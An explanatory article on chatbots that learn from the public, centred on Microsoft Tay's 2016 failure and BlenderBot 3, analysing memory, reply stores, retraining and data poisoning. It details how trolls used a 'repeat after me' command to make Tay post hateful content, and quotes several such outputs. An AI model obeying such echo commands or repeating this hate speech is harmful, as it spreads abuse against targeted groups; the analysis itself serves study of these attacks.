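# Microsoft Tay, Meta BlenderBot 3 and chatbots that learn from the public

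## How a chatbot can learn from the people who use it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Developers usually build one from text they have gathered or paid for, test it, and then release it. A few have also tried to let a chatbot keep learning after release from members of the public who talk to it. The best-known attempts are Microsoft's Tay, which the company withdrew from Twitter within a day in March 2016 after users got it to post racist messages, and Meta's BlenderBot 3, which opened to the public in August 2022. A chatbot can take in what people type in several ways, some of which leave it unchanged for everyone else. What users' messages changed in Tay therefore determines whether it proves, as people often claim, that a chatbot taught by the public will pick up the public's worst habits.

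### Where a user's words can end up

Most current chatbots run on a language model, a program that computes a reply from the text it receives. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The largest version of BlenderBot 3 has 175 billion of them. During training, a computer works through many examples and adjusts the weights slightly to make the wanted output more probable. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while the model answers, so talking to it does not change them.

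Replies still vary from one conversation to the next because the model computes each reply from its context, which is the text it receives at that moment and normally includes the conversation so far. A user who writes "call me Captain" may well be called "Captain" in the next reply because the request is in the context. The request is no longer in the context once the conversation ends.

Some systems have a stored memory, which saves text from earlier exchanges and adds it to the context later. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's version. After a user's message, the model writes and stores a short summary of anything worth keeping, so that "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!" becomes "I have a black cat." On later turns, the model decides whether it needs the memory and, if so, picks an entry, which the system adds to the context before the model writes its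 reply. To the user this looks like learning, but the model's weights don't change. Many business chatbots use a similar method, retrieval-augmented generation, to look up passages in a collection of documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, notes that this method lets developers change the information available to a system without retraining it.

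In an older design, which needs no language model, the program keeps a reply store, a database of lines that people have typed, and answers by searching it for a line that fits. The longest-running example is Cleverbot, which Rollo Carpenter conceived in 1982 and put online in 1996 under the name Jabberwacky. A blogger, Scott (2004), in *Jabberwacky*, quoted the bot's description of itself: "It stores everything everyone has ever said". *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), by Existor, the company behind the bot, explains the method with an imaginary first conversation. The database is empty, so the program waits until a user types "hello", which it saves as a good way to open a conversation. That is now the only line it has, so it answers "hello". The user then types "how are you?", and the program saves this second line as a suitable reply to "hello". The real system compares the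 whole current conversation with past ones and looks for the closest match.

A chatbot that learns this way can pick up a language that nobody programmed. Cleverbot could not fully handle Greek characters until late 2014, and by October 2015 its users had supplied nearly 40,000 rows of Greek. It also picks up whatever else people type. Existor estimated that there had been 7 or 8 billion exchanges since 1996, but the program chose its replies from only 279 million of them, partly because storage and processing power were limited. The company also left lines out for what it called social and moral reasons. Its filters, largely hand-written lists of words and phrases, kept most swearing and explicit sexual remarks out of the set used for replies. The lists were more complete in English than in most other languages. In its App Store text, the developer still warned buyers that the bot might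 say things they found inappropriate.

Developers can also turn users' messages into training examples and use them to adjust the model's weights, which changes its behaviour towards everyone who uses the new version.

### Online learning and batch retraining

Developers who want to change the weights have to decide how often. In online learning, the system updates from each new interaction while people are using it. In batch retraining, the developers collect interactions over a period, select among them, train a new version offline and release it. Google's *Production ML systems*, a teaching page for engineers, defines online slightly differently, as a model whose owners train it "continuously or at least frequently". The chance to inspect the data before it takes effect matters most for safety, and a team that retrains every night may still have it.

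*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, tried the batch method. They built a free fantasy game called LIGHT, in which each player acted out a character in conversation with a bot. The first bots were trained only on dialogues by paid workers. The team released them, collected 50,982 training examples from the players' conversations and retrained the bots, then repeated the process with another 180,010 examples. Each round improved the bots' scores at picking the right reply. The same research group built BlenderBot 3 and used the phrase "continually learns" in the title of their report, but they explained in a footnote that training happens in large batches and "the model is not updated online".

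### Imitation and user feedback

Developers can use messages from users as training material in different ways. One is imitation, in which they train the model to produce what users wrote. The LIGHT team cut its conversations into pairs, each made up of the dialogue so far and the line that a human player typed next, and trained the bots to choose the player's line. The team openly assumed that a sufficiently engaged human writes good replies even when the bot has just made a mistake. Existor claimed only that the user's side of a Cleverbot conversation was nearly 100% reliable as a sample of what a human would type. In the same passage, it mentioned people who swear at the bot or type complete nonsense, which are authentic human messages that developers would not want a bot to repeat.

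Imitating users also suits only conversations in which both sides behave alike, such as one between two characters in a fantasy tavern. But people often treat a chatbot as an assistant and give it orders, and Shuster and colleagues observed in the BlenderBot 3 report that these users do not want to receive orders back.

The alternative is user feedback, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or an accepted suggestion, which developers use to judge the model's output. The model can then learn from users without having to copy their words. Complaints in ordinary language can also serve as feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its earlier answer in response to messages such as "Could you provide more details?", then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. For requests that drew no complaint, their system generated 64 answers.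 A reward model, which is a second model trained to predict whether people would rate a reply good or bad, scored the answers using a summary of that user's preferences. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected examples.

Learning from feedback does not guarantee good behaviour. A hostile user can give a thumbs up to an offensive reply, and the model then learns to produce more like it. But the user first has to get the bot to produce that reply, whereas if the bot learns by imitating users, they can type the offensive text themselves.

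### One insult, followed through the system

Suppose a user types an insult against a religious group and no filter catches it. What happens next depends on where in the system the insult ends up. The table rows on weights apply if the chatbot is trained to imitate its users' messages.

| Where the insult lodges | Can the bot pass it to a different user? | How soon? | How can the developer remove it? |
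|---|---|---|---|
| Context | No, unless several people share the conversation | At once, within that conversation | End the conversation or cut the message from the context |
| Stored memory | Only if the developer pools memories across users | Whenever the system next recalls the entry | Delete the entry |
| Reply store | Yes, word for word | As soon as someone types a message that matches | Delete the line and any close copies |
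| Weights, through online learning | Yes, as a greater tendency to say such things | Within moments, though a single message may have too little effect to notice | Restore an earlier version of the weights |
| Weights, through batch retraining | Yes, in the same way, if it survives selection | With the next release | Drop it before training; afterwards, restore an earlier version or retrain without it |

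An insult that a chatbot has trained on can't be looked up and deleted like a line in a database, because training on it shifts a very large number of weights by tiny amounts, and training on everyone else's messages shifts the same weights. Google's *Dynamic (Online) Training* tells engineers who train online to monitor the process constantly and to keep earlier snapshots of the model in case something corrupts the incoming data. Restoring a snapshot also discards whatever the model has since learned from honest users. Vassilev and colleagues describe more selective repairs. Poison forensics traces bad behaviour back to the training examples responsible. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model, and its approximate forms, which take less computation, may avoid retraining from scratch.

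A developer can also limit the damage by restricting what the bot can say. In the LIGHT game, the bots could only pick from a list of lines that the team had vetted for offensive language. A player's insult might in principle have changed how a bot chose among those lines, but the bot could not have repeated the insult unless it was on the list. The team also checked both the players' and the bots' lines with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a message safe or unsafe and can block it.

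### Repeating, steering and changing a bot

Press reports often describe quite different events by saying that a chatbot "learned" abuse from its users. Sometimes the bot only repeated a user's words, perhaps because the user told it to, which shows little more than that the bot lacked a filter. On a public network, thousands of people can read the repeated line, though the bot would not say it to any of them in their own conversations.

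Steering a chatbot takes more effort. A user sets up a story in which the bot plays a bigot, or presses it for twenty messages until its answers drift. The bot may then write offensive sentences that nobody typed, so they look like its settled opinions. But they depend on the earlier messages in that conversation, and the bot still answers other people as it did the day before.

A bot has changed for everyone when a new user, in a fresh conversation, gets an answer that the bot would not have given before other users influenced it. This can happen through the reply store, the weights, or a memory that users share. An investigator would test for it by asking the same question from a new account before and after those users talked to the bot. A single offensive reply to a new user is weak evidence, since the model may have learned the material in its initial training. BlenderBot 3's underlying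 model, for instance, was trained on Reddit discussions before the public used it.

Users who swear out of habit at a bot that imitates them can change it for everyone without meaning to. Doing this on purpose is called data poisoning, which means supplying training data with the aim of making the trained model misbehave. Planting lines in a reply store has the same effect, although no training takes place. Other systems that learn from users can be poisoned too. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through, and how someone fed doctored samples to the malware-checking service VirusTotal until it misclassified a family of ransomware. Both attacks relied on the system updating itself from whatever arrived. Vassilev and colleagues also call Tay the first real-world poisoning attack, but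 that label fits only if users changed the bot itself, rather than just making it repeat things or steering it. Deliberate steering is usually called prompt injection or, when the aim is to get round a model's restrictions, jailbreaking. Both work even if the model's weights never change.

### Why developers want to learn from the public

Given these risks, many developers prefer to hire people to write and rate conversations. Shuster and colleagues argued in the BlenderBot 3 report that the instructions given to these workers largely determine what the data contains, so it is unlikely to match the changing wishes of organic users (members of the public who choose to use a system). They conceded that organic users may not care enough to give useful feedback, and that some are hostile.

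The LIGHT game offers some support for this. It drew 13,188 players, compared with 1,052 paid workers for the earlier dataset, and each line of dialogue cost about a fifth as much to collect, with the money spent on advertisements for the game. For the same number of lines, training the bot on the players' conversations also did more to make later players continue than training it on the paid workers' conversations. But the players had chosen to role-play in a fantasy world, and a bot that answers questions about tax or illness would have different users.

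Jin and colleagues studied more ordinary use, in an archive of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They scored how much users' requests varied in meaning, and the archive got 0.865, against 0.751 and 0.848 for two standard collections of annotated data. The second gap is small. They trained on this fixed archive and never updated a live system, and they had to filter the conversations for quality before the data was much use. Users often corrected the model's work on tasks they had brought themselves. By an automated count, 26.5% of their messages were new attempts at an earlier request with some feedback added, and the share rose to 83% after the fifth turn of a conversation. Only 1.25% were praise.

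## Tay on Twitter, March 2016

### The launch

On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman. Tay posted its first tweet at 8:14 a.m., according to *Tay AI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes the tweet as a drawn-out "hello world" with a picture of the globe in place of one "o". People could write to Tay on Twitter and on two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe. Tay also had profiles on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat but did not reply to anyone there.

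Microsoft's research division and its Bing search engine team had built Tay to study how people converse. They aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States because this group used mobile chat services the most. According to Tay's website, as quoted in OnMSFT's launch report, *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, most of the training material was anonymised "public data" that the developers had "modeled, cleaned and filtered", and a staff that included improvisational comedians had written more. The quoted passage did not specify which sites the data came from or what the team had filtered out.

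Tay could tell jokes, share horoscopes, play the party game Two Truths and a Lie and comment on selfies. Microsoft also promised on the website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", making the experience more personal. The website did not specify whether Tay would simply remember things about each person or get better for everybody as more people talked to it. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* listed the details Tay would keep track of about each user, which were nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status.

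### Sixteen hours online

Reporters who tried Tay in its first hours found it funny, rude and sometimes confusing, much like a real teenager. At about 2 pm Eastern time, someone posted about Tay on /pol/, the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for pranks and offensive material. The thread drew 315 replies, and users posted more than 15 screenshots of what they had got Tay to say on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe.

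The link to 4chan is fairly well documented. Know Your Meme cites an archived copy of the 4chan thread. Neff and Nagy cite technology reporter Ethan Chiel, who found users of 4chan and a similar forum, 8chan, sharing screenshots and explaining how to make Tay repeat racist statements. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, includes a *Washington Post* article that partly blames 4chan's /pol/ board. A later report in the database describes a 4chan post that linked to Tay's Twitter account and encouraged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language.

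It is harder to say how much of the abuse came from these forums. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a Twitter user called @pinchicagoo who joined in after other people had shown what Tay could be made to say. Tay's replies on Twitter were public, so onlookers could learn from each success how to do the same. Some users clearly worked together, but others may just have copied what they saw.

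Tay praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and called for a race war in capital letters. It wished feminists dead and insulted Zoë Quinn, a video game designer targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign aimed largely at women in the games industry. It claimed the Moon landings were a hoax and that George W. Bush was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. It posted the "fourteen words", a white supremacist slogan, at one user's request. Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and other users exploited this feature by sending it pictures of Hitler.

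Many of the worst tweets came from users who told Tay to "repeat after me", though others were Tay's own replies to questions. These replies were not politically consistent. In a tweet quoted by Fortune (2016), Tay called Donald Trump "the only hope we've got", and in another it said it would "neutralize" him with "my terrific wall".

Microsoft began deleting racist tweets during the day. Around midnight it took Tay offline, with a last message that the bot needed sleep after so many conversations. Tay had been running for about 16 hours and had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or roughly 100 a minute. Neff and Nagy count about 93,000 for the account at the end of April, and the deletions may explain part of the difference. Because of the deletions, much of the evidence survives only as screenshots. People took the screenshots because the tweets were shocking, so we can't use them to estimate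 what share of Tay's output was offensive.

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's account of what went wrong changed over the next two days. In its first press statement, on Thursday 24 March, the company called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". It added that these responses reflected how some people were talking to the bot. *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a later eWeek article, quotes a spokesperson as saying that some users had made "a coordinated effort" to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". Microsoft had first presented the offensive tweets as a by-product of learning, and now presented them as the misuse of a feature. Both explanations could be true, but a developer would fix the two problems differently.

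Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave the fullest account on 25 March in Microsoft's blog post *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He apologised for the tweets, which he said did not represent the company or how it had designed Tay. He said Microsoft would bring the bot back only when it was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent". He also explained that the company already ran a popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce, and had wanted to find out whether a similar one would appeal to people in a very different culture.

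Lee then said that the team had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies with varied groups of people and stress-tested Tay "under a variety of conditions". Once the developers were comfortable with how Tay behaved, they wanted more people to talk to it, and they chose Twitter because it had so many users. They expected to learn from these conversations and expected the AI to improve.

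Lee wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", but Lee did not call it a mistake to release the bot on Twitter or to let it post without anyone checking its replies.

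He ended by saying that Microsoft would do all it could to limit technical exploits but could not "fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". He argued that building AI well meant testing it repeatedly with many people, "often in public forums", while taking great care not to offend anyone.

Lee never said what the vulnerability was. It could have been the repeat function, a gap in the filters or a flaw in the way Tay learned from its users. He also did not explain how Tay learned, so it is unclear from his post whether users' messages changed the model's weights, were added to a store of replies used for everyone, or affected only the person who sent them. On how it learned, he said only that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people". Microsoft was still working on a fix, which may explain why he withheld the details.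 Even so, developers who wanted to avoid the same failure could learn very little about its cause from his post.

Some evidence supports what he said about filtering, though the team evidently missed some of the most obvious sensitive subjects. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity. Reporters also found that it gave bland, prepared answers about certain subjects, such as Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed in 2014. Yet according to a report carried by the public radio station WBOI (2016), developers usually stop chatbots from repeating words such as "Hitler" and "genocide", and Tay seemed to have no such protection.

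### The accidental return

On 30 March, a week after the launch, Tay's account started posting again. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Know Your Meme reports 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes. Many of them appeared in the timelines of the account's roughly 200,000 followers.

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) speculated that someone had hacked the account. Microsoft told the broadcaster CNBC that it had reactivated Tay by mistake. If so, the second failure resulted from the company's own error and did not require trolls. Microsoft also told CNBC that it would keep Tay offline while it made adjustments, but it never relaunched the chatbot.

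### Should Microsoft have seen it coming?

Few critics defended the people who had abused Tay, but many thought Microsoft should have expected the abuse. The day after the launch, Caroline Sinders, who designed and tested chatbots, argued in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016) that if users can teach a bot to be racist, its makers have designed it badly. She called it a large oversight to release a talking bot on Twitter, which had a long history of harassment, especially of women. Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, wrote that designers have failed if they do not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people.

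Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, agreed that Microsoft "should have known better", since other developers already worked to a higher standard. But in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016), she credited the company with owning its mistake. She contrasted Microsoft with Tony Veale, a Twitter bot maker who had told a conference that anyone who held him responsible for his bots' actions misunderstood agency.

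*How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) proposed a modest remedy. It argued that a bot would not need to understand the world, only to have enough knowledge to notice when a user was trying to trick it. Its author, who had experience of taking suggestions from live audiences, was surprised that a team with improvisational comedians had not prepared for hecklers.

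The computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) made a broader argument in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They attributed the problem to learning software, by which they meant any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. They argued that the code of ordinary software stays the same after release, so when users report an error, developers can usually trace it to a piece of code and repair it. Learning software keeps changing while it runs, so its developers may be unable to explain a fault, let alone fix it quickly. Testing it before release is therefore less useful for predicting how it will behave later.

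Lee had described a vulnerability that his team overlooked, but Miller and colleagues replied that learning software always has this sort of vulnerability. They argued that Microsoft might not have foreseen this particular attack, but it should have foreseen that Tay would do something nobody had planned for, and reduced that risk before the release. Adapting the legal maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse, they wrote that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They had warned developers about this in two earlier papers, from 2008 and 2011, and in the second they had said they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".

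They also questioned how closely Microsoft had been watching Tay. The company took it down within a day, but Lee did not say whether Microsoft had noticed the offensive tweets itself or had acted because of the public outcry. They thought people should have monitored Tay throughout at least its first 24 hours. They claimed that the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets, and that the attackers would have lost their audience and been unable to tell whether they were succeeding.

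That would only work if someone checked each tweet before Tay posted it. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds per check, this would have taken about nine reviewers working at once, and more at busy times. Microsoft could have afforded the reviewers, or it could have slowed the bot down, but either choice would have taken away some of the fun of getting instant replies.

Miller and colleagues made four demands of anyone who builds software that learns from the public:

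- Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns, so that it encourages good input and isolates bad input.
- Governments should regulate such software, with something like the institutional review boards that must approve university research on human subjects.
- Developers should be open about how the system works and especially about what they do not know.
- They should test it more, filter more and wait longer before letting the public near it.

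They thought that a review board would probably have rejected the Tay experiment. In a responsible version, they argued, researchers would have used consenting volunteers, regulated what went into the conversations and recorded how Tay changed. They pointed to Candid as a safer model. This social media app used learning software to judge whether posts were too hostile to publish. The software might wrongly block someone's post, but it wrote nothing that the public would read.

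They took it for granted that Tay's attackers had changed the bot, which weakens their argument. If most of the worst tweets were simple repetitions, Tay did not need to learn anything to produce them, and the opacity of learning software had little to do with it. That would hardly excuse Microsoft, because ordinary testing can find a command that makes a bot publish any sentence a stranger types, and the developers could have removed it without understanding a neural network.

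### Could private testing have been enough?

Lee and his critics agreed that nobody can predict everything people will do to a chatbot. Lee thought this justified public trials, since some problems appear only when many people use a system. Miller and colleagues concluded that developers should learn more before giving the public access.

Lee's point is partly persuasive. Microsoft had already tested Tay on varied groups, and those tests had not revealed the problem, or at least had not led the company to fix it. Volunteers in a controlled trial might have been just as polite as the earlier testers. To find the flaw in private, Microsoft would have needed testers whose job was to make Tay say terrible things. But Lee's argument applies only to misuse that nobody could have predicted, and the abuse of Tay was predictable. Twitter's harassment problem was well known, and users had been rude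 to many earlier chatbots. Neff and Nagy cite research from 2001 in which people tried to dominate chatbots and were rude to them, and a 2015 study that found people regularly swore at them.

Microsoft could also have run a less risky public trial. It could have let anyone talk to Tay in private messages while keeping the bot's replies off the public timeline. It could have collected the conversations without letting them affect the bot, or limited the number of users at first. Each of these would have let Microsoft learn how strangers behaved, with less harm to people like Quinn, who had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

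### Blaming the bot, the users or both

Neff and Nagy examined responsibility by studying how people talked about Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets about the bot's actions and personality, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read these for recurring themes and compared their interpretations. Two broad reactions stood out. Some people saw Tay as a victim, a naive machine that had reflected society or fallen into bad company, and blamed human beings. Others saw it as a threat, compared it to the murderous computers of the *Terminator* films, and blamed technology that had escaped human control. Neff and Nagy did not report how many tweets fell into each group, so their study shows the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

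The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, also noticed the first attitude in the press. Most articles said or implied that Microsoft should have prevented the problem, but a surprising number gave the impression that Twitter had corrupted an innocent bot.

Neff and Nagy found neither explanation satisfying and proposed a third, which they called symbiotic agency. They started from the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, in which a person gets something done through someone else. They argued that people act through a chatbot in a similar way, but that the bot's design also shapes what they can do. People's beliefs about the bot matter too, because they try whatever they imagine it can do, whether or not its designers intended it. Tay's designers imagined it as light entertainment, but many of its users imagined an impressionable mind that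 would show them what humanity was like, and they set about influencing it.

On this account, the tweets came from the combination of the software, its users and the habits of a particular platform. Neff and Nagy's main evidence was XiaoIce, which they described as functionally similar to Tay and which had caused no comparable scandal in China. However, they had not examined either program and said they were not trying to explain how Tay worked or why it became antisocial.

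Neff and Nagy's view partly supports Lee. If a bot's behaviour depends on who is using it and where, tests with other people in other settings will miss some of what it can do. But their view also undermines his description of the episode as an attack on an otherwise sound system. They thought his statement reflected a common assumption that users should treat a technology as its designers intended, and users of a public platform have no such duty in practice.

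Symbiotic agency is more useful for explaining how the tweets came about than for deciding who was responsible for them. The trolls are to blame for choosing to write racist messages, but only Microsoft could decide which features Tay had, where it would appear and whether anyone would check its tweets before they were posted.

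## Whether Tay learned from its attackers

According to most accounts, trolls taught Tay to be racist. BuzzFeed News reported that Tay learned from the abuse until it began to produce hate speech on its own. If so, Tay is an example of a chatbot that the public changed for the worse. But if Tay merely posted what people told it to post, we can learn little from it about the risks of training on users' conversations. Lee did not explain in his apology how Tay came to post hate speech, so outsiders had to infer it from the tweets.

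There are three main explanations for Tay's offensive tweets. Tay may have repeated text on command and kept none of it. It may have stored users' language, or adjusted its weights to it, and then reused that language with other people. Or the offensive material may already have been in the data Microsoft used to build Tay, and users only prompted Tay to produce it. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of tweets.

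| Explanation | When would offensive tweets start? | Who could get one in reply? | Where would the wording come from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo on command | Suddenly, once users found the command | Only someone who gave the command | The same user's message, moments before |
| Reuse of users' language | Gradually, as abuse built up | Anyone, even after a harmless question | Other users' messages since the launch |
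| Original data | From the first hour | Anyone who raised the right subject | Text from before 23 March 2016 |

More than one could be true, since Tay might have echoed some tweets and taken others from old data.

### The "repeat after me" function

The blogger Davi Ottenheimer described the trick in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). A user wrote "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would do its best, the user sent a sentence, and Tay posted the same sentence. A screenshot of the last tweet alone could then make the sentence look like Tay's own opinion.

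In one thread published by BuzzFeed News, @pinchicagoo first tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay through ordinary conversation, but Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then started the repeat game and got the remark. Whatever had made Tay decline evidently did not apply to text it was repeating.

The timing also suggests that Tay was echoing its attackers. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, went through the 4chan threads for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread opened at 11 a.m., apparently Pacific time, and for nearly six hours its users baited Tay more or less at random. They found it funny, but Thomas saw no sign that they had changed the bot. At 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user stumbled on the repeat command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. If abuse alone could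 corrupt Tay quickly, the trolls should have noticed before then. However, Thomas could see only the conversations that people had made public.

It is unclear how many of the offensive tweets were echoes. Ottenheimer claimed to have analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that the cause was "almost always dictation". He did not explain his method, and he called the examples he had posted "a small non-random sample". After a search of Tay's tweets, The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) attributed "many" of the nastiest ones to copying but noted that some of the weirder ones had come out unprompted. Ottenheimer quoted only the point about copying and said that The Verge had reached the same conclusion as he had.

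### A rule that somebody wrote

Thomas thought Tay's "repeat after me" command was probably an explicit rule written by a programmer, not something Tay had learned. He argued that a program built for chat does not also work well at obeying orders, and that the command was "too imperative" to have come from Tay's conversational AI. The rule probably dated from early in development, when only the engineers talked to Tay and wanted a quick way to feed it text. Tay seemed to have other such rules, including one for deflecting questions about Gamergate.

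On this view, Microsoft's mistake was poor quality assurance before release. Lee had said his team overlooked a specific attack, which implies they should have tried harder to think like a troll. Thomas thought the engineers had failed to notice and remove a command one of them had written.

He admitted that he had no access to Tay's code or test results and was extrapolating. Microsoft may also have included the function on purpose. BuzzFeed News called it a game and listed it with the photo captions among Tay's playful features. If so, the engineers knew about the function and misjudged the risk, but it was still a hand-written rule.

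In a second post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas claimed to have found the source of the rule. A reader had told him that bots in the chatrooms of the late 1990s had a similar feature. Those bots used AIML, a language for writing rules that each pair something a user might type with a reply. Thomas then found a 2001 copy of the rule library for ALICE, a free AIML chatbot, with entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". He inferred that Tay used ALICE or a similar library.

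His evidence for this is weak. In the 2001 copy, the bot responds to "repeat after me" by asking the user to have a conversation instead of playing word games. When Thomas tried the phrase on a live version of ALICE, the bot answered with three dots. ALICE echoed only when he typed "repeat this" and some text in the same message, whereas Tay responded to "repeat after me" and waited for the text in the next message. An echo command is also easy to write, so two bots can have one without sharing any code. Ottenheimer nevertheless called Thomas's work "scientific proof". The argument for a hand-written rule is still plausible, but it does not depend on ALICE.

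### Signs that Tay reused what people wrote

The best evidence that Tay reused what people typed would be a distinctive sentence that one user typed and Tay later sent to another. Thomas originally wrote that dictated text entered Tay's language system, where Tay could remix it, and that further abuse reinforced it. After searching for examples, he added a note that he now believed this was wrong, because he could not find Tay reusing dictated text. His search was informal, and Microsoft had deleted many tweets, so he could have missed some cases.

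Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching resource from the University of Texas, describes a case that looks more like learning. A troll told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September, and Tay soon tweeted the claim as fact. But the account omits who received that tweet and what came before it. Tay may have been echoing another user, or replying to the same troll with the earlier message still in its context. The conspiracy theory was also years old, so it could have been in Tay's original training data.

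Some experts assumed that Tay reused what people wrote to it. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review that Tay worked by "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words", and that it put users' text into both its personal replies and its tweets. He did not say how he knew. Microsoft had encouraged this assumption by promising that Tay would get smarter with use, but the company could have meant that it would train a later version on the conversations. In that case, Tay itself would not have changed during its 16 hours online.

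Other bots have picked up abuse in this way. Thomas reproduced a comment from Hacker News, a technology forum, by a developer whose chatbot had turned "casually racist" a day or two after he activated it. He checked his logs and traced the problem to one vitriolic person. He left the bot running, and after a few months it was much less racist but still occasionally said something offensive. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes Bot or Not?, a 2014 game in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a program. The program learned from its earlier conversations and started to go wrong after the game went viral on Reddit. These cases make it plausible that Tay reused what users said to it, but no outsider has had logs that could trace its language to particular users.

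Tay also contradicted itself in tweets that nobody had asked it to repeat. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also written "i love feminism now". When people mentioned Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic athlete who had come out as a transgender woman, Tay called her a hero in one reply and denied that she was a woman in another. A program that draws on many people's writing could contradict itself whether that writing came from trolls or from the original data. If trolls had gradually changed Tay, its hostile answers should have become more common during the day, but The Verge did not say when Tay gave each one.

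### Material from before the launch

The machine learning researcher Stephen Merity argued in *TayAndYou* (2016) that Tay was toxic before it had any contact with the public. He showed that a seemingly witty reply from Tay duplicated a response from a month earlier. He thought most of the tweets that drew attention, clever or offensive, were almost exact repeats of older text. He also thought it "entirely possible" that Tay had done no online learning.

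The duplicate is good evidence that Tay could reproduce old text nearly word for word. It is weaker evidence that the racist tweets came from old text, because Merity did not publish a count or a list of matches, and the example he gave was a joke. Thomas's timeline is also a problem for this explanation. If the original data had contained many calls for genocide, people who spent six hours baiting Tay should have drawn some out before they discovered the repeat command.

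Merity was also speculating about the software when he said Tay probably resembled a Google model, a neural network that read the previous messages and produced a reply word by word. Such a network can memorise parts of its training data, a fault called overfitting, but a program that chose from a store of replies would produce exact repeats more easily. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft, called it a search engine. Nobody has verified this, though XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, did take replies from a store. Even if Tay did the same, that wouldn't show whether it learned from users, because Microsoft could have filled the store before the launch, or Tay could have added users' messages to it.

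Google's model does show that a bot can give a disturbing answer without hostile users. Its developers trained one version on film and television subtitles. When someone asked it what was immoral, it replied "the fact that you have a child". As Merity pointed out, the model was essentially generating random film quotations.

Microsoft could help settle the question by releasing Tay's training data. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* criticises the company for describing this material only as "public data", so outsiders can't check it for accuracy or bias. Outsiders also can't search it for Tay's offensive lines.

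### The reply about Ricky Gervais

The best-known evidence that Tay learned from trolls is a tweet from 23 March. During an unremarkable conversation, a user asked Tay whether the British comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and saw no "repeat after me" before the reply, so echoing does not explain it. He thought the reply looked like a typical computer-generated sentence drawn from a large body of text. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have answered that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. Tay's original data could easily have contained the associations in the reply, since Gervais is a well-known atheist and people had argued online about Hitler and atheism for years.

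Reuse of users' messages would also explain the Gervais reply. Trolls had been sending Tay messages about Hitler, and if Tay stored them, his name could have come up more often in unrelated conversations. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) claimed that Tay had "internalized" some of the trolls' language. Its only example was the Gervais reply, and it did not identify any troll's message that could have been the source.

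The conversation itself might also have steered Tay. Ottenheimer described the reply as coming from "an invested attack", but the *Guardian* report he quoted called the conversation "fairly banal". A before-and-after test from new accounts could have distinguished these possibilities, but there is no record of anyone running one.

### Tay as a standard case of data poisoning

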